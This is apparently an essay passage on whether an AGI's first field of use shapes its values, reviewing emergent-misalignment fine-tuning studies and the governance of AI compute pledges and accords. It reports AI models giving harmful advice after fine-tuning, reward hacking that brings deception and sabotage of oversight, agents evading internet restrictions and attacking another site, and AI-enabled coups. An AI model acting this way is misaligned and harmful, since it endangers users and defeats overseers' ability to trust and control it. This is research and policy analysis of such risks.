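Both claims can be true. A child can learn almost any language, but one who grows up in Helsinki will nearly always speak Finnish. We can't tell from the thesis whether applying a system to medicine first would give it good goals.

If every sufficiently intelligent system became benevolent, as MIRI assumed in its early years, a military AI would become benevolent too. The first field of use would then hardly matter, which would weaken the case for choosing medicine.

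Turchin and Denkenberger describe a different link between abilities and goals, which would support the case. A system tends to solve problems with the tools it already has, because they take few resources to use and have been tested. A military AI would be better at violence than at negotiation, so it would probably choose violence. They compare this to a country's arms industry, which may lobby for more military action. The argument is plausible, but it concerns habits more than final goals. Experiments can test whether habits learned in one field spread to others.

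### Insecure code and bad advice

Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and called for the eradication of humanity.

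Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, training some models on secure code and others on answers containing insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither control produced the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) says, slightly more cautiously, that the broad misalignment "largely disappears" in the teaching case. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change. It seems to matter whether the assistant is giving people what they asked for or harming someone who trusts it.

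Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice has a similar effect. Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on such advice, on risky financial advice and on recommendations of extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with as few as 14 billion parameters could reach a misalignment rate of 40 per cent while 99 per cent of their answers remained coherent.

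Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared the effects of training on good and bad advice. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set, then tested them on 44 prompts that might draw out bad behaviour. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more bad behaviour than obviously wrong ones.

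| Field | Training examples | Broad misalignment in GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Secure code | No |
| Code | Insecure code in answer to ordinary requests | Yes |
| Code | Insecure code requested for teaching | Little or none |
| Health | Correct advice | No |
| Health | Incorrect advice | Yes |
| Law, education, careers, finance, car maintenance, mathematics, science | Correct advice | No |
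| The same seven fields | Incorrect advice | Yes |

Bad advice from each of the eight fields caused a similar degree of misalignment. Insecure code caused less, which Wang and colleagues attribute to how they generated the data rather than to programming itself. These results count against the simple version of the medical claim, because a medical system that learned to give harmful advice would be no safer for being medical and could become harmful in other fields.

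Even training in a trivial field can cause emergent misalignment. Anders Woodruff produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

### Some models barely change

Emergent misalignment is not inevitable. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping training earlier often prevented it. In models trained on medical data, early stopping prevented a spread to untruthfulness in 67 per cent of cases.

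Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions from the field of the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people in 60 per cent of cases before training and 80 per cent afterwards, Δ would be 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5. The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. For models trained on good answers instead, the changes were close to zero.

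Qwen's result may reflect the fine-tuning method, which changed only some parts of the model's unusual architecture, rather than unusually stable values. Domingues and colleagues averaged the results over all eight models and found that insecure code, the original cause of the effect, produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight main questions. But the same models discriminated more (Δ = 0.18), so a short list of questions can miss real changes.

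Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility, but they trained each combination of model and dataset only once. Nobody yet knows whether an AGI would be easier or harder to corrupt in this way.

The choice of examples within one dataset also matters a great deal. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5 per cent of the harmful data led to a misalignment rate of up to 60 per cent, while training on a different 5 per cent led to a rate of only 20 per cent. This difference would not show in a label such as "medical data".

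### Rewarding a model for cheating

Few developers would deliberately train a model on bad advice, but a developer can reward bad behaviour by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. If the scoring has gaps, the model may learn to exploit those gaps, which is called reward hacking.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks could also cause emergent misalignment. The tasks came from the company's own production training, and a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. Models that learned to do this behaved worse in unrelated situations, even though nothing about the field was violent or malicious.

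*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently confirmed the effect, using a simple public training environment and four or five runs per condition. Misalignment fell when the tasks were harder to cheat on. It also fell with "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable there. As with the code written for teaching, the model's behavior is the same, but the instructions change what that behavior implies about the model.

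The same experiments also tested a less successful remedy, which was to train the model on synthetic documents meant to give it a protective belief before reinforcement learning began. The model appeared to adopt the belief, but cheating still made it more misaligned. This is some reason to doubt that training on medical ethics would protect a system that its developers then rewarded for cheating.

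Wang and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained models to cheat on real coding problems. The models scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

There are many ways to reward a medical system for the wrong behavior. For example, a hospital might reward a system for shortening patients' stays, and the system might learn to send people home too early or record them as healthier than they are. Its training would then reward it for deceiving doctors, even though its stated purpose was to save lives.

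### Does good conduct spread too?

If bad conduct in one field can make a model behave worse elsewhere, good conduct might make it behave better elsewhere. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, using Mistral-7B, a small open model. They first trained it to be helpful without teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. More than 90 per cent of its answers to a set of harmful prompts were then unsafe.

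They gave copies of this model 1,000 more examples. Half were ordinary helpful answers, and half were good responses to requests in a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Even the least improved copy gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often across a broad safety test. The copies also improved in categories that the researchers had removed from their training data, such as requests for help with weapons or misinformation.

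Part of this may simply be that a model that has learned to refuse one sort of harmful request can refuse others without acquiring a better character. But Del Pinal and colleagues found signs of a more specific effect when they wrote the good answers according to four ethical outlooks. Models trained on answers that judged acts by their consequences later agreed more with other statements of that view, and models trained on answers based on duty moved the other way. An outlook based on deference to humans carried over less well.

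The closest test of medicine is an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of correct health advice, after which only 0.5 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on secure code worked at least as well, reducing the figure to 0.1 per cent. The copy trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code, so some of the original problem persisted in coding, where it began.

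### How far a habit travels

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to personas. In learning to predict text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Training on bad advice then strengthens a malicious character, because such a character would give bad advice, and the model takes on that character's other behaviour too. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

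*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this account. Fine-tuning on bad data from four unrelated fields drew on the same small set of internal patterns, which the model already had before fine-tuning. Blocking those patterns during training prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned caused it. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more fields made the broad misalignment stronger, so a little misconduct in each of many fields could do more harm than the same total amount in one.

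In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training examples in the model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content, for instance by rewriting advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

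If Li and colleagues are right, an AI that behaves well as a medical assistant might also behave well when giving financial advice, which resembles medical advice, but less well when negotiating a treaty or managing a power grid. The two accounts could both be partly true, since a persona might have most influence on questions that resemble the training data. Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of the two accounts have used different models, data and training methods, which makes it hard to test one account against the other.

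### The missing military test

No published experiment appears to have tested whether military training material causes emergent misalignment. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest thing, a working product made by training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The model was meant to run on soldiers' own computers if an enemy cut their connection to a data centre.

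The military model's score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about popular misconceptions, showed no statistically significant drop from the original's. That is mildly reassuring, but recognizing misconceptions is different from being honest or unwilling to hurt people. The developers, who work for the company that sells the system, reported no tests of its values.

Their data also show that a field's name poorly describes what a model learns. One of their four military tests covers combat medics' work, and much of what armies write concerns first aid, maintenance, planning and security procedures. Judging by the experiments on code and advice, training a model on accurate answers to openly stated questions about these subjects shouldn't corrupt it, but training it to deceive its own commanders or attack civilians might.

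Military AI could still be more dangerous because of its orders and weapons, even if military use doesn't change its character. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine two military systems, each programmed to kill its own side's enemies. If each side counts everyone else as an enemy, the two systems together have orders to kill everybody, even if neither has drifted from its creators' values. This is a better argument against a military first use than the argument that the system would inherit a military character.

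### What brief training cannot show

Batin and colleagues imagined people developing a system within medicine for years, whereas fine-tuning studies start with a model already trained on an enormous range of text, including stories about villains. If malicious personas come from that text, a system that learned only from medical records might have none to imitate. It might also lack the many examples of kindness and honesty that help a model behave well. Researchers can't use fine-tuning to distinguish these possibilities, because the model has already learned both kinds of character before the experiment starts.

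The changes are also quick to make and undo. Years of training might shape a system more deeply, or each new round might overwrite the last. Developers would also choose between versions. If a hospital kept preferring the version that admitted uncertainty and an army kept preferring the one that never hesitated, small differences could add up over many generations.

Most of the experiments use purely bad examples, but real fields mix good and bad conduct. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, incorrect health advice caused mild misalignment at 25 per cent of the data, but insecure code had to make up 75 per cent. Other kinds of data can also weaken the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each training set was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models showed significant misalignment, at 18 per cent.

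Most of these studies also rely on a model's short written answers, while a system that had run hospitals or military operations for years would have had to deal with people who disagreed with it and respond to its own mistakes.

The first artificial general intelligence may not be shaped by any single field, because today's general models learned from text of every kind, and hospitals and armed forces use the same ones. Using a model doesn't change its parameters unless the developer trains it on the results, so a company could sell one model to both without giving it two sets of values. The company would shape the model's values by choosing which records of the work to train it on and which behaviour to reward.

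Researchers could test more directly whether the first field shapes a system's values by training small models from scratch, some on medical texts and some on military ones. Within each field, half the models would learn from honest, careful work and half from harmful or deceptive work. All the models would then get the same general training and take the same tests, which would be unrelated to either field. If the medical models still behaved better than military models trained on equally good conduct, that would be evidence that the field itself shapes values.

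## Who would decide, and could the decision be enforced?

A developer chooses what to reward a system for and where its computing power goes, so a few executives now largely decide the system's values and its first use. Their government, an international body and the public could each claim a say.

### Four possible deciders

The developer has the most direct power because it holds the trained model, decides who may use it, and can move chips between projects within days. Anthropic and OpenAI used this power in 2026 when they gave selected defenders early access to their strongest hacking models. A developer can claim the right to decide because it built the system and knows it best. This is a good reason to listen to its engineers, but it does little to justify letting its executives choose for everyone.

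OpenAI has a partial answer, because a nonprofit controls the business and has a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the nonprofit kept control when the company restructured in October 2025 and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court if a charity abandons its purpose, but this mission could justify work in almost any field. The board may also be unable to impose a first use on staff and investors, even if it has the legal right to choose one. When it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

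The developer's home government can fund research, buy AI and restrict chip exports. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can also make a company fill national defence contracts before other orders. This is probably the closest American law comes to a power to set AGI's first use. The law defines defence broadly enough that presidents used it to obtain ventilators and vaccine supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. An elected government has a better claim to decide than a company because voters and courts can restrain it, but an AGI would also affect billions of people who cannot vote in its elections.

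No international body can direct an AI laboratory's work. In 2025 the United Nations set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but the panel can only publish assessments. A body in which every state had a vote would represent more people than any one government, although many of those states are not democracies. It might decide too late to matter, or its largest funders might control it in practice.

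The public decides only indirectly, through elections and by choosing products. The people who will live with the result have the strongest claim to be asked, but others usually choose the question. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the rules that won. Ordinary people can therefore influence a model's behaviour in some detail, but the participants had no say in what Anthropic would use its models for.

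Whoever decides could end up with far too much power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by Forethought, describes how. Today anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and can be stopped if enough of them refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do their work would not need their consent. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about AI systems that obey one person, systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with sole access to the systems most capable at strategy, weapons development or hacking.

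A benign first use doesn't remove the danger of a coup, because whoever can assign an AGI to cancer research can reassign it later. The danger is greater with a pivotal act or a military project, which would give its director abilities directly useful for a coup, than with a system restricted to proving theorems. It would help if several independent bodies had access to the same system and any change of use required the agreement of more than one of them.

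### What people say they want

Reliable surveys cover where people would accept AI, but none appears to cover which field an AGI should work in first. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a role in various tasks. Majorities accepted at least a small role in forecasting the weather (74 per cent), looking for financial crime (70 per cent) and developing new medicines (66 per cent). Nearly three-quarters wanted AI to have no role in advising people about their faith in God.

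Americans have limited trust in the groups that might decide. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and found that university researchers and the US military were the most trusted to develop AI. About half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in each. Most people had not yet used a general model at the time. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64 per cent of 2,000 Americans thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built.

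None of this settles which use should come first. Somebody may want AI in both medicine and weather forecasting without having thought about which should get the chips if there are too few for both. A better survey would explain what each field would lose by waiting, then ask people to divide a fixed amount of computing time among the fields. It would also need to cover more than one country.

### Why rules about applications fit AGI poorly

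Lawmakers usually regulate a technology by what people do with it. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett examined whether this works for AI in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), which he revised after the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021. He argues that "AI" is too vague and too broad to define what a law covers, because it includes everything from game-playing programs to systems that diagnose eye disease. He recommends that lawmakers start with the risk they want to reduce, then define the law's scope by how a system is made, what people use it for, or what it can do.

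He thinks definitions by application work fairly well for narrow systems. Everyone can tell whether the police are using facial recognition, and a law can also specify a technique, for example by covering only systems that learned from labelled pictures. But an AGI has no particular application, so he finds defining it that way "less fruitful". He suggests regulating capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement.

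A law that reserved the first AGI for medicine would be hard to enforce, because almost any task could qualify as medical. Designing a virus to carry genes into a patient's cells is medicine, and so, arguably, is improving the AI that designs it. The company running the AGI could even argue that building a power station for the data centre was medical work. The same model would also keep its other abilities, so it could still be used for something else.

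Definitions based on capability can cover too much. Schuett defines recursive self-improvement as an agent's ability to "iteratively improve its own performance", which seems to include a chess program that learns by playing against itself. That is too broad by his own standards. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes systems in more detail, grading each on its autonomy, its ability to affect the world, the complexity of its goals, and its generality. A regulator could then treat a general assistant that only answers questions differently from one that runs a hospital.

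Schuett's argument is about which systems a law should cover, so it doesn't rule out a first-use law. A law could identify the most capable models by the computing power used to train them, then require their owners to devote a set share of their resources to an agreed field. The difficulty would then be measuring how much the owners had devoted to it.

### What existing laws can direct

The EU AI Act already regulates both AI models and their applications. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, among other duties. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act bans some applications outright, including social scoring and, with exceptions, inferring employees' emotions at work.

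The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, while adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, or those built solely for scientific research, so it places few limits on applying a first AGI to defence or science, two of the fields people have proposed.

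Under medical-device law, American and European regulators can keep a diagnostic system off the market until the company shows that it works, but they can't order anyone to build one. Whether these rules apply depends on what the maker intends a product to do. A company that sells a general assistant and says that it is not for diagnosis may avoid most of them, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

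California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois instead regulates a particular application of AI. Since August 2025 it has banned AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work.

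These laws can keep AI out of a field or make companies more careful when they enter it, but none can make a company devote computing power to a field. They may push early use away from medicine, since a company can sell a programming assistant without waiting for a regulator. Governments that want to encourage a use have to pay for it, as the United States does with the Genesis Mission, or rely on companies to keep their promises.

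### OpenAI's promised fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to give its superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. This may still be the most specific promise about a first use.

This was a fixed amount, so it would become a smaller share as OpenAI bought more chips. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, later put its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would be 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 per cent of the 2025 capacity. The promise may have been larger, because "secured" could include chips on order. OpenAI also didn't say whether the team would get its share evenly over time or mostly in the final year.

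The team apparently never received close to a fifth of the compute. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

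OpenAI hasn't published figures for what the team used, so the evidence comes from insiders. Leike's public statement, though, fits what Fortune's sources said. The pledge was also nearly impossible to enforce. OpenAI had until 2027 to fulfill it, so nobody could prove in 2024 that the company had broken it, and no outsider had the right to inspect its records.

### The Foundation's $25 billion

The OpenAI Foundation has since made a much larger promise, in money instead of chips. When the company restructured, Taylor, who chairs its board, announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to technical work on "AI resilience", or helping society withstand the risks of AI. He set no deadline. In March 2026 Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, but that sum would also cover jobs and community programmes.

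The Foundation announced several large grants or programmes during the year:

- $100 million in April for life sciences, beginning with Alzheimer's disease, according to Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*
- more than $130 million in June for resilience, including defence against biological and cyber threats, as Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026) reported
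- $100 million in August to an organisation that helps people get treatment for hepatitis C, its largest single grant by September, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*
- more than $125 million in September for open scientific datasets, described by Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*

These add up to about $455 million, or 2 per cent of the $25 billion. The newsletter Sources reported another $250 million for research on the economy, which falls outside the two original areas. *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*, on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reports that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. If approvals count, it has met its first-year target. At $1 billion a year, the full commitment would take 25 years.

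On paper, the Foundation could afford to give money away faster. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). But most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it depends on the company's commercial success to pay for its work.

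This promise is easier to check than the computing pledge because American charities have to file tax returns and outside organisations receive the money. But it does less to determine what AGI is used for first, because none of the grants reserves OpenAI's chips or its most capable model for health or safety. A grant for hepatitis C treatment may save many lives without any AGI, and a dataset helps whichever system researchers later use. The Foundation controls the company and could ask for such a rule. In September it added Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to its board, so at least one member knows what safety researchers would need.

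### How an auditor could check a fifth

Suppose a law required a laboratory to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research. If the laboratory declares 100,000 identical chips, they provide

100,000 × 24 hours × 30 days = 72 million chip-hours

in a 30-day month, so the laboratory owes the field 14.4 million. To confirm this, an auditor would need to see:

- a complete list of the chips that the laboratory owns or rents, including those in other companies' data centres
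- the logs of the software that assigns work to chips, with the length of each job and the team that ran it
- the code, data and project plans for a random sample of jobs
- a definition of safety research that everyone had agreed on before the month began
- the amount that the laboratory spent on safety research before the rule existed

Now suppose the laboratory reports exactly 14.4 million chip-hours. The auditor reads the records and finds this:

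| What the chips did | Million chip-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Trained the commercial model to follow instructions | 6.0 |
| Screened paying customers' requests for dangerous content | 3.0 |
| Stood idle, reserved for the safety team | 2.0 |
| Ran new safety research | 3.4 |
| **Total reported as safety** | **14.4** |

Only 3.4 million chip-hours, or 4.7 per cent of the total, went to new research. If the auditor also finds 40,000 undeclared chips in a rented data centre, the total rises to 100.8 million and the share for new research falls to 3.4 per cent.

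The laboratory could have reached its fifth without falsifying its logs. Training a model to follow instructions counts as alignment under the usual definition, and screening requests does make the product safer. A company could use the same trick in other fields. If the agreed field were medicine, it could count hospital billing or the work it sells to drug companies, which it would have done anyway.

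Auditors could catch outright false records fairly easily. If 10 per cent of the reported chip-hours were fake, a random sample of 50 would have about a 0.5 per cent chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing all of them. Electricity bills would help expose undeclared chips at a known site, since 100,000 modern chips and their cooling use roughly 140 megawatts. But checking more records wouldn't settle whether instruction training counts as safety research, and auditors couldn't tell from electricity use what a chip was working on.

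A stronger rule would require the company to give a fixed number of chips to an independent body, which would choose the projects and have access to the same models as the company's own staff. The company would then gain nothing from relabelling. It could still supply older chips or delay access to its best model, but an auditor could check for both without defining safety research. The independent body would need very good security, because someone could steal the model from it too.

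### Proposals for a shared decision

Several writers would go further and share control of the AGI itself. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Member states would fund one secure laboratory, share the benefits, and ban everyone else from developing advanced AI. This would allow a joint decision about first use and end the race between companies. It would also concentrate all the power in that laboratory, so the rules for voting and for removing its leaders would matter more than its charter.

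Lewis Ho and colleagues described a less centralised arrangement in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). They outlined four possible bodies, two of which would directly affect what AI is used for. One would develop advanced AI, or obtain access to it, for countries that the market neglects. The other would give safety researchers large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models. This second body is very close to an international version of OpenAI's pledge, except that OpenAI couldn't quietly withdraw the computing power.

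The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers led by Jerome Glenn, wants governments to settle the "initial conditions" for AGI before it arrives, because it expects them to influence what a later superintelligence becomes. In 2025 a panel that Glenn chaired for former presidents of the UN General Assembly recommended a global observatory for AGI, a system for certifying it, a UN convention and a study of a possible UN agency. These measures mostly concern safe design and oversight, and they leave open which field AGI should be applied to first. They may also be late, since companies have already trained and released general models with initial conditions they chose themselves.

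### The pauses, the accord and the dialogue

The steps that companies and governments took in the autumn of 2026 were more modest. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it stopped training its most capable models, and using them with tools, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its added safeguards. That month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on companies to jointly slow the improvement of their models, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. These steps concerned safety and pace, and did not limit what a company could use its models for after a pause.

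Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The government now officially calls AI "super intelligence", so the accord's name doesn't limit it to systems far beyond human ability. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, the one-page accord asks companies for internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up problems. It creates no duty that the federal government can enforce. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president presented it as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering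 giving it legal force.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that officials and the companies added deadlines to the accord on 3 December. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the published terms covers what the models should work on.

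At the same meeting, the two sides repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The companies had chosen to apply their models to this kind of mathematics, and the government was assessing the consequences afterwards.

The United States and China agreed in late September to hold talks on advanced AI by November and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Both governments' official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), include these measures, although Beijing's says "AI" where Washington's says "super intelligence". The aims that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed before the November meeting in Shenzhen also concern safety: preventing misunderstandings,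 sharing good testing practices, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Bessent said after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The understanding limits how armed forces may use AI but does not give any other field priority, and neither side has explained how the other could check it. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which makes a shared laboratory unlikely while he is president. The auditors that the six companies are due to hire could in principle count chip-hours as well as test models, but a government or a board would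 first have to tell them which field to look for.
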